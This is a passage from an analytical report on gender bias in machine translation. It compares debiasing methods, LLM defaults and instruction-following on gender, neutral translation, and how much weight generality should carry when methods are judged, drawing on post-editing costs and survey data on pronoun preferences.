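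In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to debias Aya-expanse-8B, an open multilingual LLM. The model represented a sentence and its translation very differently, which might explain why earlier methods transferred poorly between languages. The researchers therefore trained a network on about 153,000 TED talk sentences, each in four languages, to map translations of the same sentence to nearly the same 128 numbers. They then applied INLP, an existing method that repeatedly trains a classifier to detect an attribute such as gender and removes the information the classifier used. The table gives bias scores after debiasing with English data only, averaged over gender, race and religion.

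| Test language | No debiasing | INLP in the model's own space | INLP in the shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 |

Once the languages shared a space, English data helped Dutch more than it helped English. A second debiasing method also worked better in the shared space for all four languages. The samples are small (40 sentence pairs each), and all the languages are European.

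*Multiple-Debias* covers a wider range. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, swapped words for gender, race and religion in Wikipedia text in five languages, fine-tuned two older multilingual models on the result, and added translated prompts that help a model recognise and suppress its own biased output. They tested several ways of fine-tuning. The most stable was prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added input values and leaves the model's own parameters alone. These are the gender scores:

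| Model | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, original | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| mBERT, debiased | 3.38 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| XLM-R, original | 7.35 | 8.33 | 8.60 | 3.56 | 6.96 |
| XLM-R, debiased | 8.23 | 1.67 | 9.21 | 3.70 | 5.70 |

The average score fell for both models, and also for race and religion, but a method can improve the averages and still fail in a large share of individual cases. Across two models, three kinds of bias and four languages, the score improved in 13 of the 24 combinations, stayed the same in one and got worse in ten. In Japanese it got worse in five of six. Some of these changes are tiny, and the test sentences are machine translations of an American dataset, which adds noise. Still, the XLM-R gender average improved only because of Chinese.

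Success on CrowS-Pairs may not carry over to translation, even for gender alone. The test has no source sentence, so the model has no gender cue to follow, and the ideal result is an even split between Greg and Cynthia. In the two-number model, the test measures something like the prior *b* but not the cue weight *w*. Removing gender information from a model's representations could weaken the cue along with the stereotype, because information from "she" also reaches the output through those representations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found that bias scores for word representations didn't predict bias in applications. Still, the CrowS-Pairs studies suggest that multilingual models store some bias in a form that several languages share, so a translation method might be able to target it.

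### What each method was tested on

| Method | Kind of bias | Languages | Corpus | Not tested, or fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2020 rewriter | Choosing a gender the source leaves open | Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English | No results by type of text | Ignored cues; other target languages; neutral forms |
| Gender-filtered self-training | Ignoring a gender cue | English into German, French, Hebrew, Italian and Russian | Templates; TED talks in two languages | Ambiguous sentences; little gain in Hebrew; cues in earlier sentences |
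| Adversarial training | Ignoring a gender cue; stereotyping | English into French and German | Templates | Ambiguous sentences; natural text; stereotype gap grew in German; poor quality in Czech |
| *Translate With Care* fine-tuning | Unjustified guesses; failing to use context | Six languages into English, at least two unseen | Short sentences about two people | Longer natural text; other target languages; general quality fell |
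| Shared-space debiasing | Stereotyped sentence preferences | English, French, German and Dutch | CrowS-Pairs | Translation |
| *Multiple-Debias* | Stereotyped sentence preferences | German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese | CrowS-Pairs and parallel text | Translation; mixed results by language |

All four translation methods have English as either the source or the target language. The rewriter and the *Translate With Care* model always produce English, so what they learn about English pronouns applies to every source language. The other two always translate from English, where a short list of words identifies most gender cues. Nobody has shown that any of the four works in both directions, or between two languages other than English, such as Italian and German.

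A developer could use self-training for translation out of English and a rewriter for translation into it. Together they would cover more language pairs than either alone, but each new target language would still need a program that recognises its gender forms and another round of self-training.

Extending the *Translate With Care* training to Spanish as a target language would be harder than adding another source language. Zahraei and Emami could teach their model a single neutral answer because English "one" has no gender. The Spanish equivalent is *uno* for a man and *una* for a woman, so the model would again have to guess whether the word refers to Sally or Adam.

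## Can one large language model with the right instructions do the whole job?

The most widely used translation methods each handle one direction of translation or one kind of output. An LLM that follows instructions has no such built-in limit. With only a change of instructions, the same model can translate "The professor helped the kid" into Spanish so that both people are women or one of them is a man, or it can look for wording that leaves both genders open. It can do this in dozens of languages, and because it can read a whole document, it may find a gender cue several paragraphs away.

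This objection contains two ideas that are easy to run together:

- One model: a single LLM can carry out any gender task, in any language, once someone tells it which task to do.
- One instruction: a single fixed instruction gives the right translation in every case, so nobody has to choose.

The evidence for one model is mixed but improving. One instruction fails for a reason that better models won't remove.

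### What happens when nobody mentions gender

Many people who ask an LLM for a translation probably don't mention gender, so the model's default behaviour decides the result. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues measured that behaviour with two scores. They sorted WinoMT into pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "she" or "he" for a librarian. One of the scores, Minimal Pair Accuracy, is the share of pairs in which both translations have the right gender, which for the librarian in Italian means *la bibliotecaria* and *il bibliotecario*. A system that makes everyone masculine gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs, and so does a system that follows the stereotype of each job. A system with an ordinary accuracy of 60% can have a pair score anywhere from 20% to 60%.

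The other score, Prior Bias, is the masculine share of detectably gendered translations when "they" replaces the pronoun.

In the two-number model, a system that always outputs the more probable form gets the "she" sentence right if b + w is positive and the "he" sentence right if b − w is negative, where b is the prior leaning for that occupation and w is the weight of the cue. It gets both right only if w is greater than the size of b. Minimal Pair Accuracy therefore measures how often the cue outweighs the prior, while Prior Bias depends on the prior alone.

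The table gives both scores for English to Italian. The first six rows come from the March study, which didn't measure Prior Bias in the dedicated systems. The last three come from a follow-up that Manna and colleagues published in November 2026.

| System and year of its paper | Type | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (2020) | dedicated | 6.1% | – |
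| mBART (2020) | dedicated | 38.5% | – |
| NLLB-200 (2022) | dedicated | 30.2% | – |
| Llama 2 (2023) | general LLM | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase (2024) | Llama 2 with extra translation data | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct (2024) | TowerBase trained on translation instructions | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | general LLM | 10.2% | 85.7% |
| GemmaX2 (2025) | Gemma 2 trained for translation | 43.2% | 78.1% |
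| TowerPlus (2026) | Gemma 2 trained for translation | 64.3% | 89.1% |

In March, mBART, which uses the older architecture, beat all three LLMs. Extra translation data alone didn't help TowerBase, although its attention heads already responded more strongly to the pronoun than Llama 2's. The score tripled only after instruction training, which suggests that this stage taught the model to use a signal it had already picked up.

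By November the comparison with mBART was out of date. TowerPlus had a clear lead in Italian and did better still in French (70.5%), German (79.9%) and especially Spanish. The models ranked in much the same order in all four languages, which gives some support to the idea that one good model can do well across languages. But TowerPlus kept its strong masculine default, whereas translation training weakened the default in TowerInstruct and GemmaX2.

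All of this comes from template sentences. The annotation guidelines in *ConGA* make a similar count possible on natural text from TED talks. A linguist tagged each English noun or pronoun that refers to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, based on context. First names usually counted as ambiguous, because a name is not reliable evidence of gender. In the Italian translations, the linguist tagged only words whose form shows gender, such as *reattive* ("overreacting", of women) but not *sensibili* ("sensitive"), which is the same for men and women. Each tag had a number identifying the person, so a program could compare the two languages person by person.

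| System | Ambiguous person made masculine | Ambiguous person made feminine | Woman made masculine | Man made feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 215 | 35 | 8 | 0 |
| mBART | 221 | 29 | 25 | 2 |

The LLM made a third as many mistakes as mBART with women whose gender was clear. Where the English left the gender open, it chose the masculine in 86% of the gendered translations, compared with 88% for mBART. It could also switch gender within a sentence. TowerInstruct described a single listener as dry with the feminine *asciutta* and then as nice with the masculine *bravo*. Only one linguist did the tagging, so the study doesn't show how often another would have disagreed.

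ChatGPT still made an error of this kind on 26 July 2026, when it translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" as the feminine *la governante*, as it had in September 2025. This case is hard because *il governante* normally means a ruler, so a correct translation needs another noun. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow cues much better.

### When the instruction states the gender

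A default matters less if the user can override it. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested how well overriding works with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model from 2025. They translated from English into eight languages, using the MT-GenEval sentences whose only gender cue is in the preceding sentence. They scored the translations by the stricter rule Gete and Etchegoyhen used, which requires a word of the right gender.

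| What the model received | Average of eight languages | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence with its surrounding text | 67.5% | 76.6% | 56.8% | 60.2% |
| The sentence with an instruction that states the gender | 72.9% | 81.9% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| The sentence with an instruction that the model wrote itself | 60.7% | 70.6% | 53.3% | 53.1% |

With the sentence alone, the average was 47.0%. Stating the gender worked better than supplying the surrounding text in all eight languages, so here one model and one kind of instruction worked across a range of grammars. Stating the gender helped even when the sentence already contained a cue, raising the average from 59.2% to 65.2%.

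A score of 72.9% seems low when the instruction contains the answer, but strict scoring explains part of this. The scoring counts any word that appears only in the opposite-gender reference as an error, even an article in a French date, and it rejects good translations that don't mark gender. Merx and colleagues used this rule because MT-GenEval's own rule would give an empty translation a perfect score. The comparison between rows is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

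Instructions can also interfere with one another, as Lee and colleagues found in 2024 with prompts that set the genders of several people at once. The MT-GenEval figures don't measure this.

### Asking for a neutral translation

Writing a gender-neutral translation is harder. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) with mGeNTE, a set of 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages. Half of the sentences show the person's gender, as when a speaker trusts that a commissioner will keep "his" promise, and the translation should match it. The rest leave it open, and the translation should be neutral. For "pensioners", the original Spanish translation had the masculine *los pensionistas*. One professional translator changed it to *las personas pensionistas* ("pensioned people"), where the feminine article agrees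 with *personas* and does not indicate the people's gender.

A sentence can be made gender-neutral in many ways. When three translators for each language rewrote the same 200 sentences, they agreed on the wording in only about one case in ten. A program that looks for fixed words can't score such varied translations, so Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. It lists every phrase that refers to a person, labels each one masculine, feminine or neutral, and compares the labels with the English. The translation counts as neutral only if every phrase is neutral. On 1,000 translations that people had also labelled, the judge was right 92% of the time.

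The researchers tested five open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every prompt told the model to use gendered language if the English clearly shows gender and neutral language if it does not, and included four example translations. The model had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral before translating it, so the researchers could assess its ability to recognise the right kind of output separately from its ability to produce it.

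| Target language | Labelling the English correctly (Llama 3.3 70B, F1) | Success at neutral translation, all models | General quality (xCOMET, a relative of COMET) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.94 | higher | 0.96 | 89% |
| Spanish | 0.94 | higher | 0.95 | 96% |
| Italian | 0.94 | lowest, with Greek | 0.95 | 92% |
| Greek | 0.93 | lowest, with Italian | 0.83 | 89% |

The models were good at recognising whether a sentence needed a gendered or neutral translation. Their gendered translations were consistently right, but they often failed to write neutral ones. Some models produced a gendered translation more than half the time after labelling a sentence "neutral". They might struggle in Greek because they are weaker in that language overall, but that can't explain the results in Italian, where general translation quality was as high as in Spanish. Qwen 2.5 72B did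 best overall. About one in nine of the judge's verdicts in German and Greek is wrong, so small differences between models in those languages mean little.

To find out why the label and the translation did not always match, Savoldi and colleagues traced which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's output. The label depended mainly on the rule, along with words such as "he" or "her" where the sentence had them. The model seemed to default to neutral when such words were missing. The translation depended much more on the neutral examples and the guidelines. The label "neutral" had about the same influence on translations that turned out neutral as on those that turned out gendered, so it had little effect on which kind the model produced.

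Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a single instruction on both kinds of sentence, and the models succeeded on only one kind. They failed on the other because they lacked the ability, but they are two years old, and stronger models could plausibly close the gap. The researchers found that larger models did better, which suggests the same. The texts are also all parliamentary speeches, which may be an unusually masculine setting.

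### How much the wording of the prompt matters

If one model is to do every task, its behaviour shouldn't depend on the exact wording of the request. Sant and colleagues had already found in 2024 that it could depend heavily on wording. They looked for a prompt that would make Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, follow pronouns better when translating from English. Every prompt contained five example translations. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT.

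| Prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example translations | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Examples from MuST-SHE, which contain gender cues | 46.9% | 49.9% |
| The same examples and an explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Invented examples with more women and anti-stereotypical jobs | 46.6% | 49.8% |
| Invented examples with long reasoning steps | 55.2% | 60.6% |
| Invented examples with short reasoning steps | 58.8% | 65.0% |

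Telling the model about gender bias did almost nothing in Catalan and lowered the score in Spanish. The improvement came only when the examples showed, step by step, how to work out whom the pronoun referred to. The same prompt worked best in both languages, which supports the case for a single set of instructions, but Catalan and Spanish are closely related. The prompt helped less on MuST-SHE, which tests more kinds of gendered word, and it slightly lowered general translation quality.

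The mGeNTE experiments varied the prompt in a similar way. Besides the rule and the examples, a prompt could include a description of the model's role and guidelines for neutral writing in the target language. Neutral translation worked best with both and worst with neither. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B fell to the level of the small models, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size, declined much less. So a developer who shortened the prompt after testing it on Qwen could get much worse results with Llama.

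An instruction can even make a small model's translations worse. Merx and colleagues described the intended audience and tone of each text to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Scores for how well the translations suited their purpose rose by 6.1 points out of 100 in French and 11.4 in Indonesian, but fell by 2.9 in Ukrainian and 10.4 in Javanese. In Javanese, the share of outputs that were in the wrong language or weren't translations at all rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. For Ukrainian and Javanese, a few similar example translations were safer than an instruction, so the best way to prompt this model depended on the target language.

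The researchers largely fixed this by training a small add-on to the 4B model on translations by the 27B model. Training on Ukrainian alone reduced the Javanese failures to 7.6%, and training on Javanese itself reduced them to 4.0%. The ability to follow an instruction seems to carry over between quite different languages, which is good evidence for the one-model half of the objection. The larger models in the study almost never failed in this way.

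A model can also lose the ability to follow instructions. Companies often fine-tune an LLM on their own translations to improve its quality. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on a million Spanish-English examples. They then asked it to give people the opposite gender from the one in the English text. This request distinguishes following the instruction from the model's default behaviour, because a model that ignores the instruction will fail.

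General translation quality rose slightly, from 86.0 to 87.0 on COMET, but the fine-tuned model followed the gender instruction only 17.8% of the time, more than 30 points below the original. The forgetting penalty that Saunders and Byrne had used with their 388 sentences protected the model's general abilities, such as maths and coding, but not its control over translations. Mixing 800 examples of gender requests into the training data raised the rate of following the gender instruction to 77.9%, above the original model's, but did not improve control over formal and informal address.

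The repair also depended on the wording of the prompts. Scholz and colleagues trained one version on examples of gender, formality and length requests, and it averaged 67.0% over the three when the test used the same prompts as the training. When the training prompts were worded differently from the test prompts, the average was 33.7%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The formality score in that second version was 53.8%, so its gender score must have been well below 78%. The model had partly memorised the prompts. The experiment used one small model, and Scholz and colleagues suggest that examples with more varied wording might help.

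### Someone still has to choose the instruction

Suppose that all of these problems disappear and a future model carries out every request perfectly. Merx and colleagues write translation as t = f(s, c), where t is the translation, s the source text and c the instruction. Using one model for the whole job means using a single f, but using one instruction also assumes that a single c will suit every text and every user.

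A small example refutes it. A man and a woman each want to send the sentence "I am a good friend" in Spanish. The source text s is the same for both, so with a fixed c, the model gives them the same translation, or the same chance of each translation if it draws its output at random. A translation with *amigo* is wrong for the woman, and one with *amiga* is wrong for the man. Improving f can't help, because the model receives nothing that distinguishes the two people.

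There are several ways around this, but each moves the choice to somebody else. The user can add "I am a woman", or the app can read the user's gender from a profile, but then c is no longer fixed. The model can be instructed to give every version, but then the reader has to choose. A text about several people also needs many versions, and a subtitle or printed leaflet has room for only one.

The most promising candidate for a universal instruction is a conditional one like the mGeNTE rule, which tells the model to follow the gender if the source shows it and otherwise be neutral. This rule can handle both clear and ambiguous sentences, which a method with one fixed output cannot, and it could be a sensible default for many uses if models learn to carry it out well. But the prompt's guidelines also tell the model to avoid newly coined endings and paired forms such as "he or she". A nonbinary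 person who wants *buene amigue* would need a different prompt, as would an employer that wants job advertisements to name both women and men. Savoldi and colleagues write that their neutral wording is not meant to be prescriptive and that other approaches complement it. A developer who wants translations to match the workforce would need another instruction and would have to choose which country's workforce to use.

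Even where the source makes the gender clear, a fixed rule such as "use the feminine for a woman" gives an insulting noun for a woman doctor in Russian. A better instruction might describe the situation and let the model work out the right form. Merx and colleagues tried something like this with formality, telling Gemma 3 27B that a text came from a public discussion forum where two people had just met, without mentioning formality. Among the translations that showed a choice, 7.4% were formal in German, 72.3% in Japanese and 89.8% in Hindi. They interpret this as the model applying each language's customs, since Germans tend to address strangers online informally. The same approach might produce a respectful *vrach* in Russian and *doctora* in Spanish from one instruction, but they didn't try it with gender.

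The model can also write the instruction itself. Merx and colleagues had a model read the surrounding paragraph and draft its own brief on audience and tone. This brief gave 71% of the benefit of a carefully prepared one with Gemma 3 27B and 80% with the newer Gemma 4 31B. The approach worked less well for gender. The self-written instruction scored lower than supplying the surrounding text, even though that text contained the answer (see the table of MT-GenEval results).

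If the text doesn't indicate a person's gender, an instruction the model writes for itself can't supply it, and the model relies on what it learned in training. When translating into Italian, TowerPlus then uses the masculine about nine times in ten.

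## How much should generality count when methods are judged?

People who fund, publish or install debiasing methods have to decide how much to value one that works in only one setting. The 2021 survey advised being open to such methods but did not specify how much generality should still count.

### Tools that do damage when people move them

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the portability trap, the mistake of reusing a technical solution from one social context in another without understanding that it may mislead or do harm there. Selbst and colleagues attribute this mistake to programmers' training, which treats reusable code as the most useful and elegant kind. Machine learning strengthens the habit because it classifies problems by type of prediction, so a program that sorts people into two groups seems equally suitable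 for predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee. Some researchers have made fairness portable in the same way, with a "wrapper" that fits around any such program.

A fair balance of errors depends on the setting. An employer who wrongly picks a weak job candidate wastes an interview, while wrongly rating a defendant as dangerous can keep that person in jail. A rule that suits hiring may therefore be unjust in court, and even two court districts can differ too much to share a tool.

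Selbst and colleagues also use an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards, and they had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the power. Akrich calls such built-in assumptions about use a "script".

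Translation tools also build in assumptions about how they will be used. A tool that shows a masculine and a feminine version assumes that someone will look at both and knows whom the sentence is about. This holds when a woman translates her own email, but not when a shop automatically translates thousands of product reviews overnight, so there the tool has to fall back on a default.

The warning applies to some translation problems more than others. "She is a good friend" needs *amiga* in both Madrid and Lima, so a method that makes systems follow this cue loses little when developers reuse it. The warning matters more where the source leaves gender open or local custom decides the wording, as with Russian job titles. Selbst and colleagues write that a portable approach will "almost always undo the very possibility of fairness", which is too strong for translation as a whole. But they don't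 reject all reuse. They advise developers to check whether a borrowed tool's assumptions match the new setting and to expect to modify it.

### Why researchers prize generality

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what influential researchers present as good about their work. They hand-labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers and generalisation in 89%, ahead of efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Only 4% rigorously connected the project to a societal need.

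Researchers usually supported claims of generalisation with good results on several datasets or tasks, but they rarely justified their choice of tasks or gave reasons to expect the same results elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues think this work often aims at "one model to rule them all" and neglects people with different needs.

The category behind the 89% figure includes doing well on new examples of the same kind as the training data, which almost everyone wants, even a developer who only cares about Spanish. The papers are also about machine learning in general. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science and lists generalisability among ten common values found in 100 abstracts. These studies show that researchers value generality but seldom defend it, though it may still be a sound value.

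### What narrow methods cost

One good argument for generality is that speakers of many languages may never get a debiasing method designed for their language. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues describe a "winner-takes-all" situation where well-supported languages receive most of the solutions, test sets and monitoring. They see multilingual models as a chance to study many languages without building a separate model for each.

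A model can handle many languages and still apply one culture's assumptions to all of them. About 95% of the training data for Llama 3, a 2024 model, was reportedly English. The idea that parental leave is mainly for mothers may fit the United States but not Sweden, where parents share it more equally. A general method can therefore serve speakers whom no other method serves, but apply a stereotype that doesn't fit their culture.

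Another argument for counting generality is that general methods take less work to maintain. A service with 20 languages has 20 × 19 = 380 directions of translation. One method per direction means 380 components, one rewriter per target language means 20, and a fully general method means one. Developers have to retest each component whenever the translation model changes. Google replaced its original pipeline with a more scalable rewriter partly because each new source language had needed its own classifier.

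Narrow methods are also hard to compare. If one team reports results on Arabic subtitles and another on Hindi speech, a buyer can't tell which team had the better idea. Researchers can even use "designed for a particular context" as an excuse, by testing a method in five settings and afterwards saying they meant it for the one where it worked.

Generality is evidence of a method's quality, because a method that works on languages or texts its developers never used probably does more than fit the test. Developers of special-purpose methods should also test on new material within their chosen context. A method for English-to-Spanish medical letters, for example, should work on letters from a hospital whose data they didn't use.

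### Three points everywhere or thirty in one place

Suppose a translation service can afford only one of two debiasing methods. Method A cuts the share of translations with a wrong gender by 3 percentage points in every language pair. Method B cuts it by 30 points in one pair and has no effect in the others.

Method A prevents 30,000 errors a month. If B's language pair accounts for 5% of the traffic, B prevents 30% of 50,000, or 15,000. At 10% the two methods prevent the same number, and at 20% B prevents 60,000, twice as many as A. So if every translation counts equally, B does more good once its pair exceeds 10% of traffic.

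Equal weight is a choice, however. Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers average over individual predictions without discussing it, although this can push aside groups that appear rarely in the data. An alternative is to weight each error by the harm it does. Let *q* be the share of traffic in B's pair, and let *h* be the harm of an error there, compared with an error elsewhere. Method B does more good if

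30*qh* > 3*qh* + 3(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 1 / (9*h* + 1).

| Harm of an error in B's pair, compared with elsewhere | Share of traffic above which B does more good |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 18.2% |
| The same | 10.0% |
| Twice as much | 5.3% |
| Five times as much | 2.2% |

Errors might do more harm in one language pair than in the others, for example if people use it for asylum applications and use the others mostly for restaurant menus. But if that pair had only 1% of the traffic, each error in it would have to be more than 11 times as harmful for B to come out ahead. Weighting by harm therefore helps small languages only if the difference in harm is very large.

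The managers could also give every language pair the same weight, whatever its traffic. With 40 pairs, A's average improvement is 3 points and B's is 30 / 40 = 0.75. B would have the higher average only if the service had fewer than ten pairs. Equal weighting therefore favours the general method here, though it might seem to favour special treatment.

A method already gets credit in this calculation for each place where it reduces harm, so a bonus for generality would count the same translations twice. Generality should get extra weight only for benefits the sum leaves out, such as lower maintenance costs or a better chance of working in languages that the service adds later.

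The example also favors A by assuming that it helps equally everywhere, which few methods do. If errors fell by 9 points in half the traffic and rose by 3 points in the other half, they would still fall by 3 points on average. This can happen outside translation too, as when *Multiple-Debias* improved its averages but made the score worse in ten of 24 combinations. Anyone who judges a method by its average should therefore also look at its worst result.

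### What it costs to correct a wrong gender

The value of *h* matters a great deal, but few researchers have tried to measure it. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, only 40 involved people in assessing bias. Of these, 27 had people check a system's output, 12 were surveys, and one worked with affected communities.

*What the Harm?* is the most direct measurement. Savoldi and colleagues had 88 participants, who didn't know the study's purpose, correct Google Translate output from English so that the people mentioned were either women or men. Different participants corrected the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence, so familiarity with it couldn't speed up the second version. The table gives the total for correcting all 250 sentences in each sample.

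| Target language and type of sentence | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English shows the gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender open | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 | 226 | 58 |
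| Italian, gender open | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender open | 2 h 12 min | 0 h 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender open, corrected by students | 2 h 08 min | 0 h 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 | 242 | 38 |

Professional translators corrected the first five samples, and Italian high-school students corrected the last. The feminine version took longer and needed more edits in all six samples, and all the differences were statistically significant. The gap was smallest where the English showed the person's gender. The students were faster because they changed little except the gendered words, so their figures best isolate the extra work that gender errors cause.

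The feminine version took about an hour and 40 minutes longer in Italian and German but only an hour longer in Spanish. That is roughly 35 seconds per extra sentence changed in Italian, 33 in German and 24 in Spanish. These weights are crude, but they can replace the invented ones above. If method B worked only for Spanish, and errors elsewhere took as long to fix as in Italian, Spanish would need to make up about 14% of the traffic for B to beat A. If B worked only for Italian, and errors elsewhere took as long to fix as in Spanish, Italian would need to make up about 7%.

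Savoldi and colleagues estimated the financial cost only for English to Italian. They took the average length of the three professional samples, about 5,600 English words, and applied two common pricing schemes.

- When the price rises with the number of edits, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine €177.30, so the customer pays 14% more.
- When the price depends only on the length of the source text, both cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra work for nothing.

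The first scheme doesn't fully pay the translator either, since the feminine versions took about 78% longer on average. The 14% also depends on the price list, which raises the rate at 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine average was 10.9. If the samples had been priced separately, only one of the three would have cost more in the feminine.

Ordinary bias scores are a poor guide to editing effort. For each sentence, the researchers compared the difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the difference in editing effort. The correlation was −0.19 for the amount of editing and −0.18 for time, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. So a developer can't assume that a 30-point improvement on an automatic test saves ten times as much work as a 3-point one.

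Every sentence in the study required a choice of gender, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary text. The study used one translation system, three well-supported languages and only masculine and feminine forms. Nobody applied a debiasing method, so the results measure the burden of the problem but not how much a method would reduce it. Correction time also leaves out errors that nobody corrects. A woman who can't read Italian won't notice that her application describes her as a man, and the error may harm her more than 35 seconds of editing would.

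### Different wishes within one language

Time is an even poorer measure when people disagree about the right translation. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) studied how people want pronouns such as "they" and "xe" translated. They first tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated English sentences with eight sets of pronouns into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL didn't offer Farsi). When the systems translated an established neopronoun such as "xe" instead of copying it, they produced a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases. From Danish into English, they turned the gender-neutral *hen* into "he" in about 72% of cases and never into "they".

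The researchers then surveyed people through groups such as Queer in AI and Transgender Network Switzerland. The paper gives the number of participants as 49 in one place and 44 in another. They could choose one or more of four policies:

- avoid pronouns in the translation
- copy the original pronoun
- use a pronoun in the target language that matches the person's identity
- list several pronouns

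The matching pronoun was the most popular choice, but there was no consensus, and many participants leaned towards wording that doesn't indicate gender. When German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", some repeated Liam's name, some rephrased the sentence to avoid a pronoun, some wrote *die Person* ("the person"), and some used the new pronoun *dey*.

The sample is small and was recruited through a few organisations, so it can't show how common each preference is. It does show that choosing a single language pair doesn't settle what a method should produce. An English-to-German method that always wrote *die Person* would be highly specialised but would still go against the wishes of someone who uses *dey*. This weakens the assumption that a special-purpose method automatically fits its users better than a general one.

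Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose where possible. Otherwise, they suggest that systems avoid misgendering, for instance by using gender-neutral wording. They also want developers to treat pronouns as an open class of words that can gain new members, which would require systems to handle pronouns they have never seen.

### General machinery with local settings

That recommendation combines one translation system with settings for individuals or communities. The system handles grammar, finds gender cues and stays faithful to the source in every language. A setting determines what the system does when the source doesn't specify gender, or which forms it uses for a particular person. HGAST is a modest example of local correction on top of a general system, since it uses one design but substitutes different words in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati.

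This arrangement is less convenient than a method that needs no attention once installed. Users who never open the settings will get the developer's default. Users who write their own prompts need some skill and must already suspect that the system will get gender wrong. Savoldi and colleagues also warn that personal settings can encourage people to reveal sensitive information about their gender. A setting also can't give the model an ability it lacks, such as forming the endings in *buene amigue*.

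Combining a general method with local adjustments is probably the best use of a developer's money in most cases. The general method somewhat improves translation for small languages, and a community can adjust the result without building a translation system. In the traffic example, the service could use method A everywhere and pay for B only where 27 more points of improvement in one language pair justify the expense.

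### Shared tests with local standards

Researchers could also use the same test structure for every language and let each language community decide which translations are correct. Each test would include sentences with a gender cue, sentences without one, and requests for neutral wording. Russian speakers could accept *vrach* for a female doctor, while Spanish speakers could require *doctora*. Researchers would compare each system with its own version before debiasing, so that improvements in Russian and Spanish would at least mean the same thing.

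Judging methods by local standards means giving up a single ranking. Accuracy of 90% under Russian rules isn't the same achievement as 90% under Spanish rules, and a 5-point gain in each may reflect problems of very different difficulty. Language communities without the researchers or money to develop a standard might have to borrow one from a larger neighbour, which brings back the portability trap in the test itself. A panel of local speakers can also outvote a minority, such as people who use the pronoun *dey*. Savoldi and colleagues argue that the study of bias can't be "fully standardized or static" because customs change, so each community would have to update its standard.

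### Reports that state a method's scope

The easiest change is for researchers to state where a method applies. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide to the limitations of machine learning research, covers how far results hold in other contexts and how broadly readers should take a paper's claims. Selbst and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers describe the intended uses and limits of their code.

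A statement of scope for Saunders and Byrne's rescoring method might read: "The method was tested from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, on short sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of someone with an occupation. BLEU fell by at most 0.2. The method was not tested on sentences that leave gender open. It needs a list of inflected forms for each target language." A developer working on Hindi could see from the last sentence that the method would need a list of Hindi forms.

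A useful statement of scope separates what the researchers tested from what they expect. They should also fix the intended scope before they see the results, or they can define it to include only the cases where the method worked. Reviewers who prize generality may still prefer a vague, broad claim to an honest, narrow one, so journals and conferences would have to reward honest, narrow claims. A clear statement of scope helps a Basque developer avoid an unsuitable method, but Basque speakers would still need one that works for their language.
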